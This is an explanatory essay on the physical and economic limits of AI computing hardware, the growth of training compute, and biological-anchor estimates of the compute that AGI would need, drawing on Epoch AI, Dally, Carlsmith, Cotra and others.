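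One reason nobody uses reversible chips commercially is that hardware makes up most of the cost of AI computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 and would use only about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Reversible logic also needs new circuit designs, extra room for intermediate results, and a power supply that can take energy back. Vaire's test chip, Ice River, is the first to combine reversible logic with such a supply on the chip itself, according to one of its designers, quoted in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Science News' *Low power, high tech* reports that Ice River used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip on the same calculations. But its logic was deliberately simple, mostly adders and circuits that shift bits along, according to Vaire in eeNews Europe's *vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle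 50 of energy*. Today's chips still waste far too much energy for the Landauer limit to matter, so the saving came from reusing charge.

Cooling a chip lowers the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, but refrigeration also uses energy. A superconducting memory bit can flip using about five times the minimum energy, as Amir (2026) reports in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, but only at −269°C. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 71 joules of electricity to move one joule of heat from that temperature to a room at 300 kelvin. This cancels the whole reduction in the Landauer limit, and real refrigerators need much more electricity.

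### The ultimate laptop

Quantum mechanics also limits speed. A system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 2E/(πħ) times a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. In 2000 Lloyd applied this limit to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre laptop. If it could use all the energy in its mass (mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules), it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second and store about 2 × 10^31 bits. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and correcting its errors could take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

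Rubin's 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s would have to double about 114 times to match that speed, which would take nearly 230 years at one doubling every two years. *Media Monitor* reports that MIT Technology Review considers the gap in speed the hardest to close of those it examined. Lloyd also gives a figure of about 10^40 operations a second for a kilogram of ordinary matter in which each atomic nucleus holds a bit. Rubin's speed would have to double about 78 times to reach that figure. Designers would have to solve the problem of heat long before any computer reached Lloyd's limits on speed. If each of those 10^40 operations a second erased a bit at room temperature, the computer would give off over 150 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

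### How many doublings are left?

The efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Ho and colleagues cite a slower rate of one doubling every 2.7 years for graphics processors. The table uses both rates and starts from Rubin.

| Limit on energy efficiency | Improvement left | Doublings | Years |
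|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, central estimate | 130–240 times | 7–8 | 14–21 |
| Landauer limit, 300 bits erased per FLOP | 60,000 times | 16 | 32–43 |
| Landauer limit, one bit erased per FLOP | 18 million times | 24 | 48–65 |

The top row is the most useful for conventional chips. Its estimate is roughly five to ten doublings, allowing for one standard deviation either way. The bottom row is misleading because it treats a FLOP as a single bit.

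The recent rates may not last, because much of the gain has come from using numbers with fewer bits. On 16-bit numbers, Rubin is only slightly more efficient than the best chip Epoch AI listed in 2024, Meta's MTIA, which reached 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. This comparison puts Rubin at a slight disadvantage, because Nvidia designed it mainly for shorter formats. But designers cannot keep shortening the numbers, because the 4-bit format is already the smallest that fits the usual standard, as Tom's Hardware notes. Between the H100 and Rubin, efficiency on 16-bit numbers grew by a factor of 1.6 in about four years. At that rate, seven doublings would take over 40 years.

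Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* predicts that efficiency gains will slow soon and that going much further will take reversible computing. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) is more hopeful about smaller switches and better software, though he thinks companies will have to change how they organise their work and make money. If chips stop improving in the next ten years, as Holloway expects, the cause will probably be the cost and difficulty of making them, since physics still allows conventional chips to become about a hundred times more efficient.

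## Why has AI computing power outgrown Moore's Law, and can that continue?

The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The exact rate is uncertain, with a range of four to six times a year. At fivefold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. It has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, whereas doubling every two years, as in Moore's Law, would have raised it only about sevenfold. Growth has averaged 4.4 times a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that to higher spending.

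### More chips, longer runs and more money

A developer can get more training compute from faster chips, from more chips, or by running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated how fast each of these grew among leading models from 2018 on:

chip speed × number of chips × length of run = 1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 = 3.6 times a year.

Training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year in the same data. The figures differ because developers often publish only one or two of the three numbers (chip count, run length and chip speed). For models with all three, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year. Measured in doublings, about two-fifths of the growth came from more chips, a third from longer runs and just over a quarter from faster chips.

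Google trained one of its models on 800 processors in 2016, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 in 2024 (Rahman, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*). By 2025, the largest machines had more than 100,000 AI chips and used as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

More money pays for the extra chips and the longer runs, so multiplying by it as well would count the same growth twice. But we can divide the growth differently, into spending and computation per dollar. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, so each dollar must buy

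5 / 3.5 = 1.43

times as much computation as it did a year earlier. Fivefold growth is about 2.3 doublings a year, of which spending supplies 1.8 and cheaper computation 0.5.

### How much comes from smaller transistors

The peak speed of Nvidia's best AI chip rose about 5,000-fold between 2012 and 2024. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, divided this increase into five factors in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024).

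| Change | Gain in speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 32 times |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5 times |
| Smaller transistors | 3 times |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 times |
| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | 2 times |

Multiplied together, they give

32 × 12.5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 4,800.

Dally explained the factors in a talk in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The second factor is reduced overhead. Before a chip can carry out an instruction, it must fetch and decode it and collect the numbers it needs. On the older chips Dally used for comparison, this preparation took about 30 picojoules and one multiplication and addition took 1.5, so nearly all the energy went on preparation. Nvidia then added an instruction that multiplies two small tables of numbers in one step. Preparation still takes 30 picojoules, but it now covers 128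 operations, which together take 110.

Over roughly the same period, the computation needed to train a leading model grew by a factor of about 10 million, or about 23 doublings. Smaller transistors accounted for 1.6 of those doublings, or 7%. Each chip became 5,000 times faster, so by Dally's account developers got the remaining factor of 2,000 by using many chips at once.

That share is probably too low. Dally measured the benefit of smaller transistors by performance per watt, but smaller transistors also let Nvidia fit many more of them on a chip, and the circuits for the larger instructions need that space. The factor of 5,000 also overstates the chips' improvement, because it compares 32-bit arithmetic in 2012 with 4-bit arithmetic in 2024 and includes skipped zeros as work done. Training has mostly used numbers longer than 4 bits. This helps to explain why chip speed rose by only 41%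 a year in Epoch AI's data on training runs, whereas Dally's figure implies a doubling every year. More of the growth must then have come from adding chips. AlexNet, the 2012 model at the start of Dally's comparison, was trained on two chips, and Llama 3.1 on about 8,000 times as many.

### Why fewer bits make a chip faster

To multiply two numbers, a chip combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication. Two 16-bit numbers need 256 of these small products and two 8-bit numbers need 64, so halving the bits cuts the work of multiplying to a quarter. It only halves the work of moving the numbers, because a wire uses the same energy for every bit. The overall gain from each halving should therefore be between two and four times. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which should give a gain of between 8 and 64 times, and Dally's figure of 32 falls within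 that range.

The drawback is that a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Suppose that nearly all of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) lie between −0.2 and 0.2, but a few reach −0.8 or 0.8. If the 16 values are spread evenly over the whole range, they are 0.107 apart, so most weights are rounded to one of three or four values. If the chip instead treats weights above 0.2 as 0.2 and those below −0.2 as −0.2, the values are only 0.027 apart. This makes the few large weights badly wrong but the rest four times more precise. Dally finds that choosing this cut-off well makes four bits almost as accurate as six. Nvidia also gives every group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale, which adds half a bit per number.

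These methods cannot continue for long. Halving the number of bits per number twice more would leave one bit, which can represent only two values. If each halving sped up the chip about 3.2 times, as earlier ones did, the two together would make it about ten times faster. Training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months.

Dally is more optimistic and expects formats well below four bits, though he also said that the easy steps have already been taken. He points out that compression can store numbers in less than one bit each on average, but a chip would have to unpack them before multiplying them.

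### Price and energy

Epoch AI estimates that since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year after inflation (with a 90% range of 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Little of this gain comes from using shorter numbers, because Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

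Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It also grew by an average of 49% a year between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did but is about 200 times as powerful, so it gives 37 times as much performance per dollar.

AI computation has therefore kept getting cheaper even though transistors have not, with performance per dollar doubling in slightly less than two years. The GB300 offers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, although TSMC makes both with versions of the same manufacturing process. This is a problem for Holloway, who assumes that computing stops getting cheaper when transistors do.

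Nvidia's profit is also part of the price. Google's TPU v6e provides 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI counts only what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and an outside customer would pay more. Large buyers can save a good deal by designing their own chips, but they can make that saving only once.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, as Epoch AI found, while the record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is growth of 3.3 times and 2.3 times a year, so each watt provides

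3.3 / 2.3 = 1.43

times as much computing power as a year earlier. The result agrees well with Epoch AI's older estimate for individual chips, an improvement of 40% a year.

### Memory, chip size and packaging

A chip can calculate only as fast as its memory delivers the numbers. This matters most when a model generates an answer, because it produces one token at a time and the chip has to read all the model's weights for each one.

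A model with 200 billion weights of 4 bits each takes up 100 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 can read 8,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read all the weights 80 times a second and produce one token each time. Each token needs about two operations per weight, which comes to 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The chip's peak is 2 × 10^16, so it uses less than 0.2% of its arithmetic capacity. If the chip answers 100 people at once, it can use each weight 100 times after reading it, which raises the share to 16%. But it must also store and read a separate record of each conversation, and each person waits longer. Training leaves much less of the capacity unused, because the chip works on many tokens at the same time.

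At a chip conference that ServeTheHome reported on, the memory maker Micron said that the speed of AI chips triples every two years while memory bandwidth less than doubles. At those rates, chip speed grows 243-fold in ten years and bandwidth less than 32-fold. Improvements in memory density have also slowed. Density once grew 100-fold in a decade but only doubled in the last one, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips and costs at least three times as much per gigabyte as standard memory.

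Memory has become the largest cost of an AI chip as a result. It rose from 52% of spending on components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, as Somala (2026) shows in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. The processor silicon accounted for only about 13%, so even free transistors would cut the cost of the parts by about an eighth. (SemiAnalysis also disputes that transistors have stopped getting cheaper, and says their cost is still falling on TSMC's newest processes.)

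Designers have partly made up for slow memory with faster links between chips and better systems. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Chips also cannot get any larger, because a lithography machine can expose only a little over 800 mm² of silicon at once. Nvidia's H100 was already close to this limit. A Blackwell processor joins two chips, each as large as the limit allows, with a link that carries 10 terabytes a second. Dally admitted that counting the pair as one processor was cheating "a little bit".

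Joining chips in this way takes advanced packaging. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processors and stacks of memory sit close together on a shared base with very fine wiring. Few factories can do this work. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor silicon. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on production that year. Phones and other products use most of the remaining silicon, so AI companies could in principle get several times as much silicon by outbidding the makers of those products. To get more packaging and memory, they have to wait for new factories. TSMC went from packaging roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025.

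### What could hold back growth in the next few years?

The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Some suppliers are still speeding up. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But training compute has grown twice as fast as total chip production. That can continue only while the largest training runs use a growing share of the world's chips.

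**Electricity.** In November 2026 the largest AI data centre, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 megawatts, somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the next two at 946 and 824 megawatts. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028, almost as much as the 56 gigawatts they have now. The forecast depends on how many planned sites companies would really build, but it suggests that a lack of power will delay at least some of them.

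A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be 25 times larger by the time a site planned today opens, so companies have to pay for capacity long before they know whether they can use it. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, up from the current record of 1.5 million at Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If nobody opens a larger site before then, the record will have taken about 11 months to double instead of seven.

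According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), Goldman Sachs expected Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle to invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, roughly 76% more than in 2025. In June, Epoch AI calculated that these five companies' investment was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep increasing investment at this rate. Computing infrastructure's share of American GDP had already doubled, from 0.7% to 1.4%.

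AI developers' own bills are rising even faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing costs grow about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It considered four possible limits: electricity, chip production, training data, and latency (the delays as data passes through a very large model). It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was trained with about one ten-thousandth of that computation.

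So far, growth has kept to this path. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That is 25 times as much as GPT-4, which came out two years and four months earlier, so compute grew almost exactly fourfold a year. The largest run now has to grow another 400-fold by the end of 2030, or about threefold a year.

Data-centre plans provide a second check. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be able to complete more than 225 runs the size of GPT-4's each month by the end of 2027, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. In nine months, that makes

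225 × 9 ≈ 2,000 runs,

a fifth of what the forecast needs. A site five times as large would follow after about 16 months if records kept doubling every seven months, or after about 25 months if they doubled every 11. A nine-month run could then finish in January 2030 in the first case and near the end of that year in the second. The forecast therefore still looks reasonable, but with the slower doubling it has almost no time to spare.

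The forecast also describes what is technically feasible, which companies may choose not to do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers put much of their computing power into experiments, to be sure of a method before paying for a very long training run. Grok 4 did not seem much better than smaller models such as GPT-5, possibly because it lacked other companies' improvements in method. If extra computing power is more useful for experiments or serving customers, the largest training run could fall behind the forecast while total computing power keeps growing on trend.

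### China has the power but not the chips

The limits differ between countries. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in the United States has 946 megawatts.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity | 56 gigawatts | 24 gigawatts |
| Usual time to build | 18–24 months | 12–18 months |
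| Planned investment in 2026 | $764 billion (five companies) | $102 billion (four companies) |
| Power of the example site | 946 megawatts (Colossus 2) | 170 megawatts (Horinger) |
| Computing capacity of the example site | 1.5 million H100s | 81,000 H100s |

Epoch AI's report puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, although the figures in the table imply about 5%. Horinger has 18% as much power as Colossus 2, so even at 7%, Colossus 2 gets about 2.6 times as much computation from each megawatt. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites a similar estimate from SemiAnalysis, that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient.

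An AI site at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, is larger than Horinger, with the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). Companies build there because power is plentiful and costs less than half as much as in Beijing. Another 50 gigawatts of Chinese data centres are under construction or announced, as Világgazdaság reports in *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026).

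Filling them with chips is much harder. American export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips, and all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia ships, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Huawei's main problem is again high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these would put Huawei's computing power output that year at about 1% of Nvidia's.

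Chinese companies also import chips, smuggle them and rent them in other countries. ServerNews estimates that the total computing power available to them, including these chips, is equivalent to 4.6 million H100s and will rise to 8.8 million in 2027. The present total is a little more than twice what Broadcom shipped for Google in a single quarter. A country that has cheap electricity and builds quickly can therefore still fall far behind in computing power.

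### Must growth slow down?

One reason to expect a slowdown is that leading developers' computing power is growing faster than the world's. Suppose two companies together buy 10% of all new AI chips, and their purchases grow fourfold a year while production grows 2.5-fold. Their share rises by a factor of 1.6 each year, so they would need the entire supply in just under five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as production does. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to approach this point within a few years. It argues that speeding up production would take dramatic economic changes, because investment in AI is already near $1 trillion a year.

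Total investment cannot keep multiplying either. If the five American companies' spending kept growing by 76% a year, it would reach

764 × 1.76^4 ≈ $7,300 billion

in 2030, nearly ten times this year's amount.

Longer training runs will stop helping even sooner. Epoch AI calculates that runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, and that there is little point in making them longer than about nine months. A developer who waits can start with better chips and methods and still finish first. The largest runs should reach that length around 2027, though it could be any time between 2025 and 2029. Without this factor, growth of five times a year would fall to

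5 / 1.4 = 3.6 times.

Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, possibly spread over several sites, but they would then run short of chips and money sooner.

Several factors could delay a slowdown or reduce its effect. Most AI computing power still belongs to companies other than the leading developers, so the leaders can grow faster than the industry for some time by buying or renting a larger share. Their revenue is also growing quickly, and an August 2026 Epoch AI study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If AI makes its users much more productive, investment of several trillion dollars a year could pay for itself. Better methods may also reduce the computation needed for a given ability.

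The first two replies are good reasons to expect fast growth for another two or three years, and Epoch AI itself thinks present trends can last until 2030. But the slowdown will still come, because AI's share of the world's chips cannot exceed 100%. If the argument about productivity is right, it could come much later, but AI has not yet had an economic effect large enough to support spending on that scale.

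If training budgets and run lengths stopped growing now but price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, training compute would still grow about sevenfold in five years, compared with about 3,000-fold at the present rate. Even the slower growth would depend on cheaper memory and packaging, which now make up more than three-quarters of an AI chip's component costs.

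## How much hardware would artificial general intelligence need?

The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so most estimates of the hardware AGI needs start from it. There are two quantities to estimate: the FLOP/s a computer needs to run a mind at human speed, and the total FLOP needed to train one. The second is much harder to estimate because an adult brain is already trained, and it is unclear whether to count only the decades in which one person learned or also the hundreds of millions of years in which brains evolved.

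### Computation to run a mind

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started with the retina, because scientists understand it better than most nervous tissue. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second,

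or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. This assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programmers could imitate it just as efficiently. Kurzweil scaled up from several parts of the brain in *The Singularity Is Near* and settled on 10^16 calculations per second.

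Another method is to count signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another, and each carries a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second on average. Imitating one signal might take a single FLOP, if all that matters is how strongly it affects the next neuron. It might take 100 if finer details matter. The lowest and highest results are

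10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s and

10^15 × 2 × 100 = 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The middle of this range on a logarithmic scale is 1.4 × 10^15. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts, compared four methods of estimation, and gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does.

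Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, considered a more demanding goal, copying a brain in working detail. Their estimates depend on how much of the biology the copy has to include. For the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible, they estimated 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts (2015). The lowest figure covers the firing of neurons, the next adds the electrical behaviour inside each cell, and the highest adds the cell's chemistry.

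The table compares these estimates with Nvidia's Rubin, which performs about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Rubin processors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 1/40 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10^15 | 1/4 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | 2.5 |
| Carlsmith, top of the range | 10^17 | 25 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing of neurons | 10^18 | 250 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10^22 | 2.5 million |
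| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical detail | 10^25 | 2.5 billion |

The last two rows probably say little about AGI. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and at body temperature the Landauer limit is 3 × 10^−21 joules per erased bit, so the brain can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot be doing 10^22 FLOP/s, let alone 10^25. Those figures are the computation needed to simulate the brain's physical details. Simulating every electron in a pocket calculator would likewise take far more computation than the calculator does.

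A single chip therefore exceeds Moravec's estimate and Carlsmith's central one, and three chips together exceed Kurzweil's. Nvidia's H100 already performed about 10^15 FLOP/s in 2022. If Carlsmith is right, the hardware to run a human-level mind has been on sale for four years, and its price has not been the obstacle to AGI. Developers have instead lacked the right software, which for a neural network mainly means the weights it learns in training.

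Speed is also only part of what hardware has to provide. If a model needed one 4-bit weight for each of 10^14 synapses, it would take up 50,000 gigabytes, which would fill the fast memory of more than a hundred leading AI chips. On the other hand, today's language models suggest that AI may need less computation than a brain does. At about 10^12 FLOP per token, a model that writes three tokens a second, roughly the speed of human speech, uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or a three-hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure. (Models often make up for this by writing far more than a person would before they answer.)

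Estimates of the computing power needed to run AGI matter most for what would happen after someone built it. If one human-level mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, could run up to 1.5 million such minds at once, though slow memory would lower the number.

### Six ways to estimate the cost of training

The best-known estimate of training costs is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), which Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, wrote for Open Philanthropy. She tried to estimate when companies could afford to train "transformative AI", which she expected to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. The "anchors" are quantities from biology that might resemble the amount of computation this training would need.

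The smallest is what a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra thought AI would need more, because it learns from far more data than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. She therefore set the median for this hypothesis a thousand times higher, at 10^27.

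The largest is everything that animal brains have computed since neurons first evolved. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, the total is

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra gave most weight to hypotheses between these two, which combine the size of the brain with the way neural networks learn. She assumed that a transformative model would use 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, ten times her figure for the brain, and have about 3 × 10^14 weights. The computation needed for training then depends on how many examples the model needs and how much experience each one contains. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word, but it may take months to show whether a decision in a research project was good. Cotra calls the time until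 feedback the effective horizon, and it was her largest source of uncertainty.

A simplified version of her calculation assumes ten examples per weight, or 3 × 10^15 in all. If each example lasts one second, training takes

10^16 × 1 × 3 × 10^15 = 3 × 10^31 FLOP.

If each example lasts an hour, it takes 3,600 times as much, or about 10^35. If each lasts a month, it takes 8 × 10^37. Cotra's own medians range from about 10^31 for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones.

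The remaining hypothesis keeps the long horizons but assumes the model has only as many weights as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. With ten examples per weight, each a year long, the same arithmetic gives about 2 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra doubted that researchers would soon find such a compact design, because it would have to do millions of operations with each weight, while ordinary networks do between one and a hundred.

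| Hypothesis | Approximate training FLOP | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours or days | 10^35 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than evolution | No estimate | 10% |

The figures for the genome and the middle horizon come from the simplified arithmetic. All the figures assume the methods of 2020, and each summarizes a distribution spanning many powers of ten. Cotra also ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of anything from there up to 10^27, reasoning that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have done it. DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II.

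Cotra makes clear that her probabilities are judgements. She put the chance that a long-horizon network, or anything needing less computation, would work at 80%, but thought someone could reasonably put it at a third.

### From FLOP to a date

To estimate when transformative AI might arrive, Cotra forecast how fast effective compute would grow as companies spent more, chips became cheaper and methods improved. She took the probability of transformative AI in each future year to be the probability that a company could then afford to train it. Epoch AI says this approach treats computing power as a key bottleneck. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022) by the blogger Scott Alexander.

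The middle date is easy to reproduce roughly. The three cheapest hypotheses have a combined probability of 35%, and the next one adds 30%, so the halfway point lies near 10^35 FLOP. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23. Effective compute therefore had to grow by a factor of

10^35 / 10^23 = 10^12,

and doing so in 32 years takes an average growth of 2.4 times a year (10^(12/32)).

Other forecasters did not fully accept this method's results. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament into Cotra's model and got earlier dates than the same forecasters gave when asked directly.

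### Why the date now looks too late

By 2022, Cotra had moved her median date to 2040. In February 2026, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that the report's main premises had held up very well. AI had improved mostly because companies built enormous data centres, and better methods had multiplied the effect of that computing power. But a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible to him.

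Alexander traces the error to the growth rates, using a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared Tom Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson were both close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, but they left out the lengthening of training runs. Their largest mistake was expecting algorithmic progress to make training only 30% more efficient each year, when the measured gain was 200%, a tripling. Together with 3.6-fold annual growth in physical computation, that made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year.

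The effect on the date is large. This table keeps the same gap of 10^12 and changes only the rate at which it closes.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast (average implied by her date) | 2.4 times | 2052 |
| Same, but efficiency triples each year | 5.5 times | 2036 |
| All of Epoch AI's measured rates | 10.7 times | 2032 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes 16 of the 20 years. The calculation assumes that growth does not slow down, which it probably will.

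Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from a study of image recognition. The study found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. This is an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra lowered the rate to about 30% because researchers had worked directly on that test, while nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI. Over six years, a 30% yearly gain multiplies efficiency by about 5, a 68% gain by 23, and a yearly tripling by 729. Lowering the rate therefore made it less accurate, but 68% would also have been far too low.

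Cotra extrapolated a trend from matching AlexNet, a task that turned out to be a poor guide. Alexander explains that it was an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the large improvements, whereas the most advanced AI still had plenty of room for them. Recent estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also put the gain at around three- or fourfold a year. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on estimating this gain than on any other main part of the model.

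### Davidson's addition

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy took into account that AI can help to develop better AI, which Cotra's version had left out. He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, that would take almost four years, and at Cotra's average rate it would take more than ten. Davidson assumed slow growth beforehand, but his median was still three years, because AI that does a fifth of the work speeds up both research and investment, and its share of the work keeps rising.

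This feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. When Alexander wrote in February, he thought the feedback had barely begun, so it could not explain why AI was ahead of the forecast. METR's November report on Anthropic's speed-up suggests that it has now begun in earnest. If that speed-up came earlier than Davidson expected, his model may soon underestimate the pace of AI progress for a second reason.

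### Can the brain tell us anything about dates?

Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", arguing that brains and computers use resources so differently that we cannot use the brain's computation to predict when AI will match it. He considered FLOP/s no better a measure than watts. Computers have drawn 20 watts, as the brain does, for decades without becoming intelligent as a result.

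Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if there were a sensible way to count only the power used for useful computation. *Bio Anchors*, a collection of extracts from Alexander's posts, includes part of the exchange. One clear advantage of FLOP over watts is that AI has improved fairly regularly as training compute has grown. But this shows only that more computation helps, not that the amount needed for AGI is related to nematodes or childhood.

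Yudkowsky also objected to treating new methods as a steady gain in efficiency. He said Cotra's reasoning implied that the techniques of 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy similarly doubted that chatbots like ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, could match GPT-3 however far they were scaled up.

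Mark Xu, another researcher, replied that each method benefits from more computation only up to a point, and that new methods then let AI keep improving at larger scales. Carl Shulman, who has worked with both MIRI and Open Philanthropy, added that researchers tend to find these methods once they have enough computing power to experiment. If that is right, the long-run trend could continue even if the methods of 2006 failed completely at Go, because people replaced them in time.

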